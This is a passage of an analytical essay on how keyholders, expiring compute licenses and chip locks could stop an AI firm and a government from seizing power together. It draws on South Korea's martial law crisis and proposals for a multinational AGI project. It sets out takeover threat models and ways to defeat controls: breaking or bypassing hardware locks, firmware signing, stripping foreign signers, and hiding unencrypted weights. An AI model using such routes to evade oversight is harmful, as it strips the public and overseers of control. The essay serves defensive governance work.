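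The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members demands it. Just before 1:02 a.m., 190 lawmakers did so, according to The Korea Times' *2 years later, Assembly security officer recounts holding off martial law troops* (2026). Yoon complied at a cabinet meeting at 4:30 a.m. But The Dong-A Ilbo's *Court rejects Yoon's martial law claim* (2026) reports the trial court's finding that he had told one commander to carry on even if the Assembly voted to end martial law, because he could declare it a second or third time.

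The soldiers' behavior helps explain why the vote took place. Park You-soo, an Assembly security officer, told The Korea Times that he grabbed two of them and held on until they all fell to the floor. He could tell that they were highly trained and holding back, since armed soldiers could easily have overpowered the staff. The Assembly had the legal power to end martial law, but the Constitutional Court concluded that the vote was possible only because of public resistance and the "passive execution of duties" by soldiers and police.

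A Seoul court sentenced Yoon to life in prison in February 2026 for leading an insurrection. He denies that his declaration of martial law was an insurrection, and the appeals court will rule on January 26, 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Appeals court to rule on ex-President Yoon's martial law case* (2026).

### How much of the executive falls at once

The convictions support the second premise. The Dong-Ilbo's *Former President Yoon gets life for insurrection* (2026) reports that the court also convicted the defense minister, the heads of the national and Seoul police, and the Assembly's former security chief, who took part in the blockade. In September another panel sentenced five former military commanders to between 9 and 18 years, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). If each of these offices had held a key,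 the keys would have looked well divided, but one man's decision would have captured most of them in a single evening.

Other parts of the executive did not go along. The Constitutional Court found that the prime minister and the relevant ministers never countersigned the proclamation, though the law required it. Yoon went ahead without their signatures. He later falsified the document to hide the lapse and then destroyed it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). The ministers had in effect withheld a key, but Yoon could physically proceed without it. If a chip needed a valid signature to run, the same refusal would have stopped it from running, at least for as long as the lock worked.

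Yoon also chose whom to ask. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* describes how he told six ministers of his plan, summoned six more to make up a quorum, and began the meeting once four of those had arrived. He never notified another seven. A k-of-n rule allows similar selection. Under a 3-of-5 rule, the partners can go to the three holders most likely to agree, and the other two may learn of the request too late or not at all. A better design would send every request to all five and impose a waiting period before a license takes effect. This would add very little burden to routine renewals.

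The firm's keys may not all be lost together either. The calculation above assumes that the board sides with the chief executive, but boards can dismiss chief executives. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, then took him back within five days after most of the staff threatened to leave. The board acted independently but couldn't make its decision last. This suggests that a firm's board might warn of a pact or delay it, but that its key should be counted as lost once the pact is in place.

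### What it means to depend on the firm or the executive

The third premise is plainly false if it means that the firm or the executive appoints and pays every other holder. It could instead mean that the executive can use force against every holder. That is true of anyone within the country's borders, but it doesn't establish the conclusion, because arresting a keyholder requires people willing to make the arrest and warns everyone else.

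The table below applies both meanings to the United States, where the leading firms are based.

| Holder | Who appoints it? | Who pays it? | Who can arrest or replace it? | How fast can it act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress and the opposition party | Voters | The Treasury, under budgets Congress passes | Federal agents can arrest members, but only voters or the chambers can replace them | Hours to refuse consent, months to pass a law |
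| Federal courts | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Treasury, and Congress cannot cut a judge's pay | Congress can remove judges by impeachment | Hours for an emergency order, months for a final ruling |
| State governments | State voters | State taxpayers, with federal grants | Federal agents can arrest officials, but only the state can replace them | Hours to refuse consent, months to sue |
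| Rival AI firms | Shareholders and boards | Customers, including the government | The executive can prosecute their leaders or redirect their compute | Hours, if they know of the request |
| Independent auditors | Usually the firm | Usually the firm | The firm can hire someone else | Weeks or months |
| Employees | The firm | The firm | The firm can dismiss them or replace them with AI | Hours |
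| Career officers | The president, with the Senate's consent | The Treasury | The president can relieve them of command | Minutes |

Employees and officers can act fastest on what they see, but they also depend most on the partners. Legislators and state officials are much more independent but rarely know what is happening inside a data center. *AI-Enabled Coups* addresses this mismatch by recommending that information about a model's capabilities and uses be shared with many employees, executive officials, legislators from all major parties, and independent auditors. Davidson and colleagues also want to spread decision-making authority, for instance through contracts that let either the firm or the government veto especially dangerous projects. They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. A veto shared between the firm and the government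 gives no protection when the two are colluding, so the relevant recommendations here are those that involve other people.

### Legislators and the opposition

The Korean Assembly could act that night because the opposition had won the previous election. Kwak (2025), in *South Korea's Impeachment Tests*, counts 19 members of Yoon's own party among those who voted to demand an end to martial law. The motion would have passed without them, with 171 votes when it needed 151. Kwak points out that this check is practically impossible to use when the president's party has a majority.

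Party loyalty protected Yoon for a while even after the troops withdrew. Impeachment needed two-thirds of the Assembly, and the first attempt failed because his party boycotted the vote, according to Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea*. The second passed on December 14 with 204 votes, after tens of thousands of people had protested.

A key held by the legislature may therefore be controlled by the president's party. The obvious remedy is to give the opposition a key. The United States already trusts opposition leaders with comparable secrets. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president may limit notice to eight members of Congress, four from each party. Those members can object, but they can't veto the operation. A key would give the opposition a veto, a large new power that a party out of office might be tempted to use in unrelated disputes.

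The type of key also matters. Korean lawmakers held a stop key, so martial law continued until more than half of them could get into a blockaded building and vote. If the army had needed the Assembly's consent to continue, keeping lawmakers out would have defeated Yoon's purpose. Kwak proposes a similar rule, requiring a president to get the consent of two-thirds of the Assembly before declaring martial law, or within about 72 hours if an emergency prevented the Assembly from meeting. An expiring compute license has the same advantage, because partners who arrest an opposition keyholder still lack the signature they need to renew it. They would have to force her to sign or replace her with someone who would.

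They could also mislead her, which would be easier. An opposition legislator has few technical staff and strong political reasons not to look weak on defense when a request cites national security. Her independence protects the public only if she can find out what she is approving.

Legislators could also delegate the job to a board of technical experts. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that Congress give such a board binding authority over a government-run AI project. The project would need the board's approval to train new models or to give AI systems wider permissions. The board would understand these requests better than most legislators, but it would be no more independent than the people who appoint it. Davidson and colleagues suggest that the legislature approve both appointments and removals for the top positions in a centralized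 project. Approval of removals matters more here, because a president who can dismiss the board's members can quickly get its approval.

### Courts and state governments

The president nominates federal judges but doesn't necessarily control them. In South Korea, all eight sitting justices voted to remove Yoon, including some whom he or his party had appointed, according to The Boston Globe's *How S. Korea democracy prevailed over reckless leader*.

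Speed is the larger problem. The Constitutional Court took 111 days to decide, and the decision was less secure than the unanimous vote suggests. Removal needed six votes, and one of the court's nine seats was empty, so three justices could have kept Yoon in office, instead of the four needed on a full court.

A judge could act much faster as a keyholder, because declining to sign takes no time. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court is a precedent. Its judges approve or refuse secret surveillance requests from the US government. The chief justice picks them from among sitting federal judges, so the president has no say in who serves. But the court usually hears only the government's side and has approved the great majority of requests. A court with a compute key would need to hear someone argue against the request, perhaps a lawyer chosen by the opposition. It would also need someone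 to carry out its orders, and the US marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive. Judges would not have to depend on the marshals if chips checked the judges' signatures directly.

In theory, state governments look like better key holders than any other domestic candidate except the opposition. Their own voters elect them, they raise most of their own money, and several states usually have governors from the party that doesn't hold the presidency. For now, they mainly have a right to information. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The act does not require an independent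 audit or give any state official the power to stop a training run.

The act also defines catastrophic risk by physical and financial damage, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in losses, from a single incident. A quiet seizure of power might cause neither. California could amend the law, but in December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to sue states over their AI laws. The president can also take command of a state's National Guard under some conditions. States would be credible keyholders only if Congress gave them the role by statute, so that a president could not remove it by order. They would also need someone with the skills to assess requests.

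### Rival firms, auditors and employees

A rival AI firm has the technical skill that legislators and judges lack, and a commercial motive to expose a competitor. Davidson and colleagues argue that several projects with similar capabilities could monitor one another's systems in high-stakes settings, and that militaries should develop their AI with models from several independent providers. But a rival is poorly placed to judge whether a request is legitimate, because it gains whenever a competitor's training run stops. A president who can redirect one rival's compute to the firm he is colluding with can also probably redirect every rival's, so one order could defeat the keys even if ten rivals held them. Rivals would be more useful as inspectors who report to another keyholder.

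Auditors depend on the firm because it usually chooses them, as it apparently does under the White House accord, and decides what they can see. Access can matter more than skill. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of researchers searched a model for a hidden objective. Teams that could examine the training data found it, and a team that could only question the model did not. A legislature could reduce both kinds of dependence by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on the industry and setting their access by law. Even then, audits take weeks, and an auditor can do little about a model that the partners never submit. An audit may be most useful as a condition for a license, so that the holders refuse to use their key if the firm withholds the data.

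Employees see the most and have the least protection. Their main strength has been their numbers, as OpenAI's employees showed in 2023, though they used it to bring back a chief executive the board had fired. AI that does their work weakens this power, because a firm that no longer needs its researchers has no reason to fear losing them.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests ways for employees to act on what they know. Technical staff could trigger an emergency pause. A dissent channel would appoint a surrogate to argue an anonymous employee's case, and whistleblower law would protect people who speak up. For urgent warnings, she points to CRITIC, a US system for sending critical intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year, it cut the time a message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. CRITIC is a good model for most dangers, but in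 a joint seizure of power it would deliver the warning to one of the plotters. A warning channel for that case would have to reach the opposition and the other keyholders at the same time.

### Career officers, and what changes if AI replaces soldiers

South Korea's officers divided roughly by rank. The senior commanders sent troops and organized arrest teams, and they are now in prison for it. People further down obeyed slowly, without exactly refusing. The troops inside the Assembly told Park's colleagues that they had to wait for orders because nobody had confirmed the vote on their end. This slowness gave the lawmakers the time they needed, which was only about two and a half hours from the declaration to the vote.

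If AI-controlled robots had replaced those soldiers, the outcome would have depended on how their developers had trained them. Robots trained to put the president's orders first would have broken down the doors and removed the lawmakers before there was a quorum. Shame, appeals to them as fellow citizens and the threat of prison would not have stopped them. A single automated unit at the Assembly could have been enough if the rest of the army had stayed in its barracks. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967 and that only 10 soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

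Robots that put the law first could have been a firmer check than the soldiers were. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI to follow the law and requiring several officials to approve major military orders, possibly with a judicial veto. Law-following AI is the most hopeful possibility in this subject, because a machine that reliably refused illegal orders would be a check wherever it was deployed.

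Training robots to refuse unlawful orders would be hard. A president can lawfully declare martial law but can also abuse that power, and the trial court's explanation of its verdict on Yoon's declaration ran to 1,234 pages. The robots would have had minutes to judge whether it was lawful. They would also have relied on others to tell them whether the Assembly had voted, and Yoon's commanders could have kept that news from them. Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems have less context than people and are easier to fool. In a joint seizure of power the problem is worse, because the firm that trains the robots is one of the partners and would not intend to teach them to refuse.

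Automation therefore affects other people besides the officers. Judges, legislators and governors are independent of the executive largely because arresting them requires people who might hesitate. Once the executive has automated police and soldiers that can make those arrests, it can reach every domestic key holder at once, which is a second common cause.

### Can only outsiders block a joint grab?

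Domestic keys do not always fall together. In the arithmetic above, two domestic holders unaffected by the pact would cut the risk from 5.8 percent to 0.06 percent, the same as two foreign holders. The most plausible candidates are an opposition party and a group of states with governors from different parties, neither of which owes its position to the president or the firm. If both had to approve every license for running frontier models, a pact between the president and the firm would not be enough during the build-up and the training, when the partners still depend on human police and soldiers.

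The claim becomes more accurate as the partners manage to replace those people. If a pact backed by loyal AI forces gave each of the two domestic holders a 50 percent chance of falling, and they fell independently, the overall risk would be about 1.3 percent. But the same wave of arrests would probably take both, which would put the risk closer to 2.5 percent, some forty times higher than with two holders out of reach. The host government's police cannot arrest a foreign holder in her own country, though she is not necessarily braver or better informed than an opposition leader.

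A more defensible conclusion is that domestic holders can block a joint grab early if the law gives a required key to people outside both the firm and the executive, but that nobody should count on them once AI has taken over the work of coercion. No country has yet given a domestic holder such a key. The existing state law and the auditor schemes produce information, which would stop a joint grab only if someone who received it had the power to refuse.

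## Whether a lock holds when the firm and the state own the machines

A keyholder in another country can refuse to sign without fear of arrest. But her refusal stops the firm and the government from using the chips only while the lock on each chip withstands their attempts to break it. In a joint seizure of power, they have the chips, control the buildings, employ the engineers, command the police and can give orders to the company that designs the chips.

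Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, distinguish covert attackers, who cheat only if they can avoid detection, from overt attackers, who don't mind being detected. They treat an AI developer under domestic regulation as covert. Such a firm fears whistleblowers and inspectors, so it can trust only a few employees to tamper with a few machines, which it might then report as lost. A firm with the government as its partner has much less to hide and can have hundreds of technicians open the chips. Tamper-evident seals deter a covert attacker, but they don't stop an overt one unless somebody outside can respond. For overt attackers, Petrie and Aarne want a device that permanently disables the chip before anyone gets past the lock.

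### Why an expiring license works better than an off switch

The firm and the state can block a stop message by cutting the data cable and shielding the building from radio signals. But if the chips need a license that expires, this also blocks new licenses, and the chips stop working when the current one runs out. Petrie calls this design a deadman's switch.

Because accidents can also cut cables, Petrie suggests keeping outages from stopping legitimate work with licenses that last for days, to give engineers time to restore contact, and backup routes such as satellite links or a courier with a storage device. Much longer licenses would offer little protection. A 2024 report by Petrie and colleagues on flexHEG, a sealed-enclosure scheme, gave three months as an example of a renewal interval. Partners who had just renewed for that long could get through most of a constitutional crisis before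 they had to ask again.

The partners could also fake an outage and then ask for longer licenses as a precaution. Holders who have couriers ready can refuse this without endangering ordinary users. Holders must also keep their signing keys safe, since chips would stop for good if every copy were lost. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several places, but the partners could seize a backup kept inside the host country.

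A smaller problem is that an owner could leave licensed chips idle and save their allowance for later, because the allowance in Petrie's design counts operations rather than days. Petrie and colleagues suggest usage reports as a remedy, and a secure clock that makes licenses expire by date would also work.

### Chips without locks

Expiry is useful only if the partners cannot get around the license. They could use chips without locks, get the designer to change the chips' software, physically break the locks, copy the weights in unencrypted form, or train a new model on hardware the keys don't control.

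For now the easiest of these is to use chips without locks, because nobody has yet built the locks into AI chips. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding them to all the leading designs would take one to four years. After the new chips went on sale, it would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older ones to stop being useful for frontier development, a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. If designers started in January 2027, older chips would drop out of frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034. Partners who only wanted to run a finished model could use the older chips for longer.

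Adding locks to existing chips might be faster. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought engineers could design and test one such version of flexHEG in less than two years. But Petrie and Aarne warn that attackers may be able to separate an added part from the chip more easily than a built-in one.

Outsiders are well placed to check new chips, since TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and inspectors there could compare its shipments with a registry. Older chips are harder to check because they are already in the host country. Scher and Thiergart say inspectors could begin immediately with simple methods, such as counting the chips in each data center and installing cameras to make sure none leave. The host government would have to grant them access before it had any plan to seize power. It would probably ask for an exemption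 for military clusters, which could leave it and the firm with the chips they need to seize power.

### A new model, or a copy of an old one

If the holders refuse to license a training run, the partners could train on unlocked chips that belong to someone else. Epoch AI finds that a lot of the world's AI compute is not used by the top AI labs, and a government could order its owners to hand some of it over. Foreign governments could use satellites to watch for new data centers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect those above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 NVIDIA H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret buildings.

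The partners may not need a new model if they have an unencrypted copy of an existing one. No inspector can prove that such a copy doesn't exist, and flexHEG's encryption would come too late for a model the firm had trained on ordinary chips. For later models, Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside one data center with strong security and monitoring that site closely. Foreign inspectors could do the monitoring.

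Such a copy is of limited use while the locks on running models hold, and it becomes outdated if the partners cannot train a successor. But these limits do little to stop the partners if the old model is already good enough to administer a state and they have enough unlocked chips to run it.

### The chip designer's signature

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip at a low level. Many advanced chips accept new firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's cryptographic signature. If the lock is part of the firmware, the company that signs updates can remove it from every chip. For most AI chips this company is NVIDIA, which would in effect hold a master key even if it were not an official keyholder. The US government could order NVIDIA to use that key. Google designs its own AI chips, so if it were the colluding firm, the chip designer would already be part of the collusion.

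A firmware lock is the quickest kind to introduce. Petrie and Aarne describe a version for existing chips that would require occasional authorization from the manufacturer or a regulator. This might work well against smugglers, but it would add almost nothing against a joint seizure of power, because the AI firm and the government could give orders to both the manufacturer and the regulator.

A lock's designer might refuse to help break it. In February 2016 a US court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI get into a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and six weeks later the government dropped the case because an outside party had found another way into the phone. Apple's refusal didn't keep the phone locked, but it gave the public a warning and some time, which would also be valuable in a joint seizure of power.

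It would be safer if the designer could not change the lock alone. The chip could accept only updates signed by several parties, some of them abroad, or the license check could be fixed in the circuits, as in Petrie's design, where no update can change it. If updates are possible, the key holders must also protect the list of signers. In the 2024 flexHEG design, each update can change who approves the next one and how many votes it needs. A colluding firm and government could get one harmless-looking update approved and use it to remove the foreign signers, so changing the list should require more signatures than an ordinary update.

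The designer also draws the circuits, so it could build in a back door. Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture a more serious threat from states than physical attacks on finished chips, because it would spread to an entire production run. The designer could let outsiders look for one by publishing the plans for the lock while keeping the rest of the chip secret. Petrie suggests taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. If every chip has the back door, one good scan could find it. If only 1 percent do, a sample of 300 would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one. The inspectors would have to choose the sample themselves.

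These checks depend on where the chip designer and the factory are. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that China now gets more of its AI computing power from Huawei than from NVIDIA, at least on paper. A joint seizure of power in China could therefore rely on a domestic designer, and foreign signing authority over NVIDIA's chips would matter less there each year.

### Can a state break the locks?

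Researchers disagree about whether a state could defeat the best secure enclosures. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that this was unclear. A year later Petrie and Aarne wrote that states "can likely compromise" them, though the cost per device was hard to estimate. In the companion report, Petrie and colleagues say that the devices must withstand even state-level tampering for all parties to trust them. By Petrie and Aarne's assessment, the best current enclosures probably do not meet this requirement.

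It is unclear how well existing tamper-resistant devices would withstand an attack by a state. Petrie and Aarne found only four with the top physical rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but an older IBM device was broken. The four also protect small security processors, whereas an enclosure for an AI chip has to let out as much as 1,200 watts of heat, and openings for cooling could give attackers a way in. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which drew on interviews with more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, still lists a tamper-proof module for model weights among the ten most important things to develop.

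Petrie is more hopeful about locks inside the chip, because an attacker would have to disable most of thousands of small circuits without damaging the working parts next to them. Ansari doubts that such small circuits leave enough room for all the protections they need, but agrees that even a state could not economically alter thousands of chips one at a time. He concludes that a lock need not be unbreakable if breaking it leaves evidence, and compares this to how international nuclear inspectors work.

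That standard is sensible for a treaty between states that expect to deal with each other for decades, but less suitable here. People who expect to gain control of a country might pay far more per chip than a treaty violator would, and evidence that appears after they have won is of little use. Chips that are destroyed when someone tampers with them would help more. Petrie and Aarne describe enclosures that respond to an intrusion by sending a damaging voltage through the chip, permanently changing thousands of tiny switches inside it, or burning its surface, so that a failed attempt ruins the chip. But a method of attack that ruined half the chips would leave the partners with the other half, and a false alarm could destroy an honest owner's hardware.

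### Time to bypass

The useful measure of a lock is its time to bypass, which is how long it keeps working once whoever has physical possession of the machines sets out to defeat it. This time depends on how many chips the attackers need. If they take *d* days to develop a method and can then unlock *r* chips a day, they will have *N* unlocked chips after *d* + *N*/*r* days.

Suppose the firm and the state need 20 days to find a way to bypass the lock, can then unlock 1,000 chips a day, and want 10,000 chips. Their time to bypass is 20 + 10,000/1,000, or 30 days. For 100,000 chips it would be 120 days. If the designer signs new firmware instead, the number of chips hardly matters, because one signature works on all of them.

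Suppose the foreign holders refuse to renew the licenses on day 0, when the current ones have seven days left. The partners may already have been trying to break the locks in secret.

| Head start before the refusal | Licenses run out | Partners have 10,000 unlocked chips | Days in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Day 7 | Day 30 | 23 |
| 10 days | Day 7 | Day 20 | 13 |
| 20 days | Day 7 | Day 10 | 3 |
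| 23 days or more | Day 7 | Day 7 or earlier | 0 |

The partners can do the first 20 days of work on a few spare chips in a private laboratory, where inspectors at the data centers won't see it. Opening 10,000 chips is much harder to hide. A lock that takes a long time to break on each chip is therefore more useful than one whose weakness is only hard to find. Shorter licenses would stop the machines sooner but would not delay the day the partners unlock them.

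A 30-day lock is useful only if someone can act within 30 days. South Korea offers a rough example. If foreign key holders had refused on the night President Yoon declared martial law, and his side had immediately begun trying to break the locks, the locks would have lasted until January 2. The Assembly suspended him from office before then, by impeaching him on December 14. The Constitutional Court removed him 111 days after the impeachment, so a country that relied on its court for the final decision would have needed a lock that lasted about four months.

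A lock should therefore hold for as long as the slowest institution that has to respond needs, plus time for a head start. If no institution is ready to respond, the refusal only postpones the seizure by a month. Even a month could matter if the partners had already replaced their officials with AI and could not run the state without it.

### Who owns AI compute, and where it is

A foreign government can also act if some of the machines are on its territory, by sending police into the data center to turn off the power. Koopmanschap and Barten note that an operator can shut off power to a whole facility from a single point. This works on old chips as well as new ones, and the partners' technicians cannot get around it from their own country.

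How much compute foreign governments could control this way is uncertain. The bank MUFG's *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), which cites Epoch AI and the Federal Reserve, gives the United States about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent, the European Union less than 5 percent and other countries 5 percent. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China at about 11 percent, measured by electrical power. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count of frontier chips, China has 1.12 million out of 20.2 million, or about 5.5 percent. These estimates probably differ because they cover different dates or kinds of chips. The choice of unit does not explain the gap, because China has relied heavily on weaker chips, which should make its share of chips larger than its share of computing power. It seems safe to say only that China's share is between 5 and 15 percent.

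Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Its *AI Chip Owners* counts chips by the owner's nationality and leaves out those smuggled into China. Companies may build data centers abroad, so these figures do not show how much American-owned compute is outside the United States.

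Placing machines abroad does not guarantee foreign control either. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Yi, Nie and colleagues (2025) reviewed 775 data center projects outside the United States to see how often an operator's nationality could bring a site under another country's legal authority. They conclude that a country may lack sovereignty over data centers on its own soil if foreign companies run them, and that the US government can regulate compute abroad through the operators. If an AI firm and the US government tried to seize power together, they could use that same authority. The host country would need its own guards at the site and its own control of the electricity supply.

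| | Cryptographic key | Physical custody abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips does it cover? | Any chip with a lock, in any country | Any chip on the holder's territory |
| What does it rely on? | The lock | Guards and control of the power supply |
| What if the holder does nothing? | The chips stop when the license expires | The chips keep running |
| How could the partners defeat it? | Break or avoid the lock | Replace the machines, or use force |

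Custody is more robust than a lock for the machines it covers, but it covers only some of them. Suppose a firm has 30 percent of its compute abroad and loses all of it. A job that would have taken 70 days with all its machines would now take 100. The partners might not have to wait that long, because five American companies hold so much compute that a US president could replace the lost machines with a few orders at home. Custody alone could stop a joint seizure of power only if most of the compute the partners could reach were abroad. With a smaller share abroad, it would mainly buy time, as a lock does.

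## Foreign governments as keyholders

A foreign government is the clearest candidate for a keyholder that could survive a joint seizure of power. The president and the firm's chief executive cannot appoint its leaders, cut their pay or send police to arrest them. They can still threaten it or offer it a deal, but it has its own army and intelligence services. If it is a democracy, its leaders also answer to voters whom the president and chief executive do not govern.

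A foreign government may also have a strong motive to refuse. In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) discuss the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If progress then became fast enough, that project might be able to raise an army, disarm other states and become a de facto world government. They call this speculative but think it plausible. In that scenario, a joint seizure of power in one country would threaten every other country too.

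Foreign governments have less reason to block a joint seizure of power if AI progress is slower. The seizure might then change only who rules the host country, and democracies have often readily accepted dictatorships among their allies. A foreign keyholder protects the host country's public most reliably when the keyholder's own independence is also at risk.

### A multinational project modeled on Intelsat

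*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes the most concrete proposal for giving other governments keys. The proposal comes from Forethought, the research organization that published *AI-Enabled Coups*, and is modeled on Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global satellite communications network. Several governments would own a joint AGI project, which would hire one or more AI companies to do the work. The member governments would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project.

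The plan has nine founding members. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the semiconductor supply chain. Taiwan is essential too, since TSMC makes most advanced chips there, but the plan leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join as an ordinary member.

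Half of the project's data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches for all the data centers. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to decrypt them. In the proposal, the switches and encryption are meant to guard against "defection by the US," for example by taking full control of the data centers after creating AGI. A president and a contractor who meant to seize power together would have to take control in much the same way.

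Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes a plan in which the United States would decide most questions alone and other countries would have a real say over only a few. It explains that this limit makes the plan easier for Washington to accept and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy. This is a sensible compromise for a project that needs American support, but protection against a joint seizure of power then depends on whether other countries have a say over the right decisions.

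The author describes the note as work in progress, does not plan to continue this line of research, and says that many of the details are surely wrong. The author's main worries are that the arrangement would be very unusual, that it could make decisions badly and slowly, and that it might concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. The last worry matters a great deal here because the plan would replace several competing firms with one project, leaving the majority owner and its contractor with no domestic rivals at the frontier.

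### What six keys out of nine would do

Two-thirds of nine is six, so any six founders could decrypt the weights and any four could prevent it by refusing. If the partners already controlled the United States' part, they would need parts from five of the other eight founders.

Six founders could also decrypt the weights without the United States, and they would have their own data centers to run the model on. Of the 84 possible groups of six, 28 exclude the United States. Any US government would probably reject this and ask for a rule that requires its consent. That rule wouldn't weaken the protection against a joint seizure of power, because any four of the other founders could still block decryption.

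MacAskill and Hadshar make a rough estimate of how much safety the extra governments add. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20 percent chance of wanting to turn the project into an autocracy, so the chance that four leaders would all want this is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. But under the six-of-nine rule, the partners could ask all eight governments and use whichever five agreed. If each has a 20 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that at least five do is about 1 percent. That is still low, but it is some thirty times higher than 0.2⁵, the chance for five countries named in advance. The 1 percent figure also assumes that the eight governments decide independently.

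A larger problem is that the other founders' parts of the key no longer matter once an ordinary machine in the United States holds a decrypted copy of the weights, because the partners could move that copy to commercial data centers outside the project. To keep their veto, the other founders would need chips that never release the weights unencrypted and that require their renewed consent at regular intervals.

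The kill switches might fill this gap, but much depends on whether a founder can use one alone. If each can, the data centers keep running only while all nine agree, which protects well against a joint seizure of power but lets any one government stop the project. If several must act together, the number required must be small enough to reach without the United States.

The switches also differ by location. The local government can cut the power to a data center in Japan or Germany. In the United States, the partners could block a shutdown signal from abroad, so the founders would need a license that expires unless renewed.

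Without such a license, the US half of the compute could be enough. The plan proposes training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. If a run used all the project's machines, the US half alone could support a run 1.5 to 5 times as large as the biggest one without the project.

### How many votes the United States would need

The founders' votes are separate from their parts of the weights. The United States would have 52 percent of the equity, and the other founders would have 15 percent together. The plan reserves 10 percent for countries that agree not to train frontier models themselves. New members could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes.

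Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as which values and rules to train into the AI, when to deploy it, and whether to release its weights, need two-thirds. If all the equity carried votes, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders together could supply them with a third of a point to spare. If those eight held equal shares and one refused, the United States would also need votes from newer members.

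Not all the equity would carry votes, however, and much depends on whether "two-thirds" means two-thirds of all the equity or only of the voting equity. The table assumes it means voting equity.

| Which equity carries votes | US share of the votes | What the US still needs for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 14.7 points |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8.9 points |
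| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | Nothing |
| Only the founders' 67% | 77.6% | Nothing |

The third row describes the project both before it has sold any shares and after companies have bought all the shares for sale. In either case, the United States alone would have a two-thirds majority.

To prevent this, the plan's summary also requires two-thirds of the founding members to agree to major decisions, which gives four founders a veto however the equity is divided. But the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, and it omits the founders' veto, the kill switches and the divided weights. It also counts treaty amendments as major decisions, so a government with two-thirds of the votes could rewrite any remaining protections.

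These are probably oversights in a rough draft, and a few more sentences would fix them. The draft has one useful protection that the summary lacks. It says the limits on what the AI is trained to do should prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. If the other founders could test for this before each deployment, they could base any refusal on evidence about the model, not just suspicion about a president.

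### Britain's consent to the atomic bomb

The United States has given a foreign government a veto over a decisive weapon before. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use the atomic bomb against anyone else "without each other's consent." They also set up a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to oversee the joint work.

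Britain consented to the use of the atomic bomb against Japan with little fuss. *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009) reports that Britain's military representative in Washington told London on April 30, 1945, that the Americans would soon need an answer. Officials discussed the proper form for giving it, and Churchill initialed the text on July 1. The US State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) record that the representative announced Britain's agreement on July 4 and that the committee "took note." The consent covered any use against Japan, so the Americans did not have to ask again before dropping the second bomb.

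Hymans describes two common explanations for why Britain did not object. One is that British leaders thought they were too weak to do so and hoped that going along would win them atomic cooperation after the war. The other is that Churchill wanted the bomb himself, mainly as a counterweight to the Soviet Union. Hymans thinks both explanations wrongly treat Britain as a single actor. Churchill's three main advisers on the bomb all had reservations about using it without more diplomacy first, and one of them, the ambassador in Washington, went on his own initiative to the US secretary of war to suggest giving Japan 48 hours' warning. But Churchill refused to let the full cabinet or the military chiefs know about the project. Clement Attlee knew "absolutely nothing" about the weapon when he replaced Churchill as prime minister shortly before the bombings.

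In practice, one man held the foreign key, and he agreed with the people asking for his consent, so nobody learned whether the Americans would have obeyed a refusal. They had the bombs and the aircraft, and no lock would have prevented them from using the bombs without his consent.

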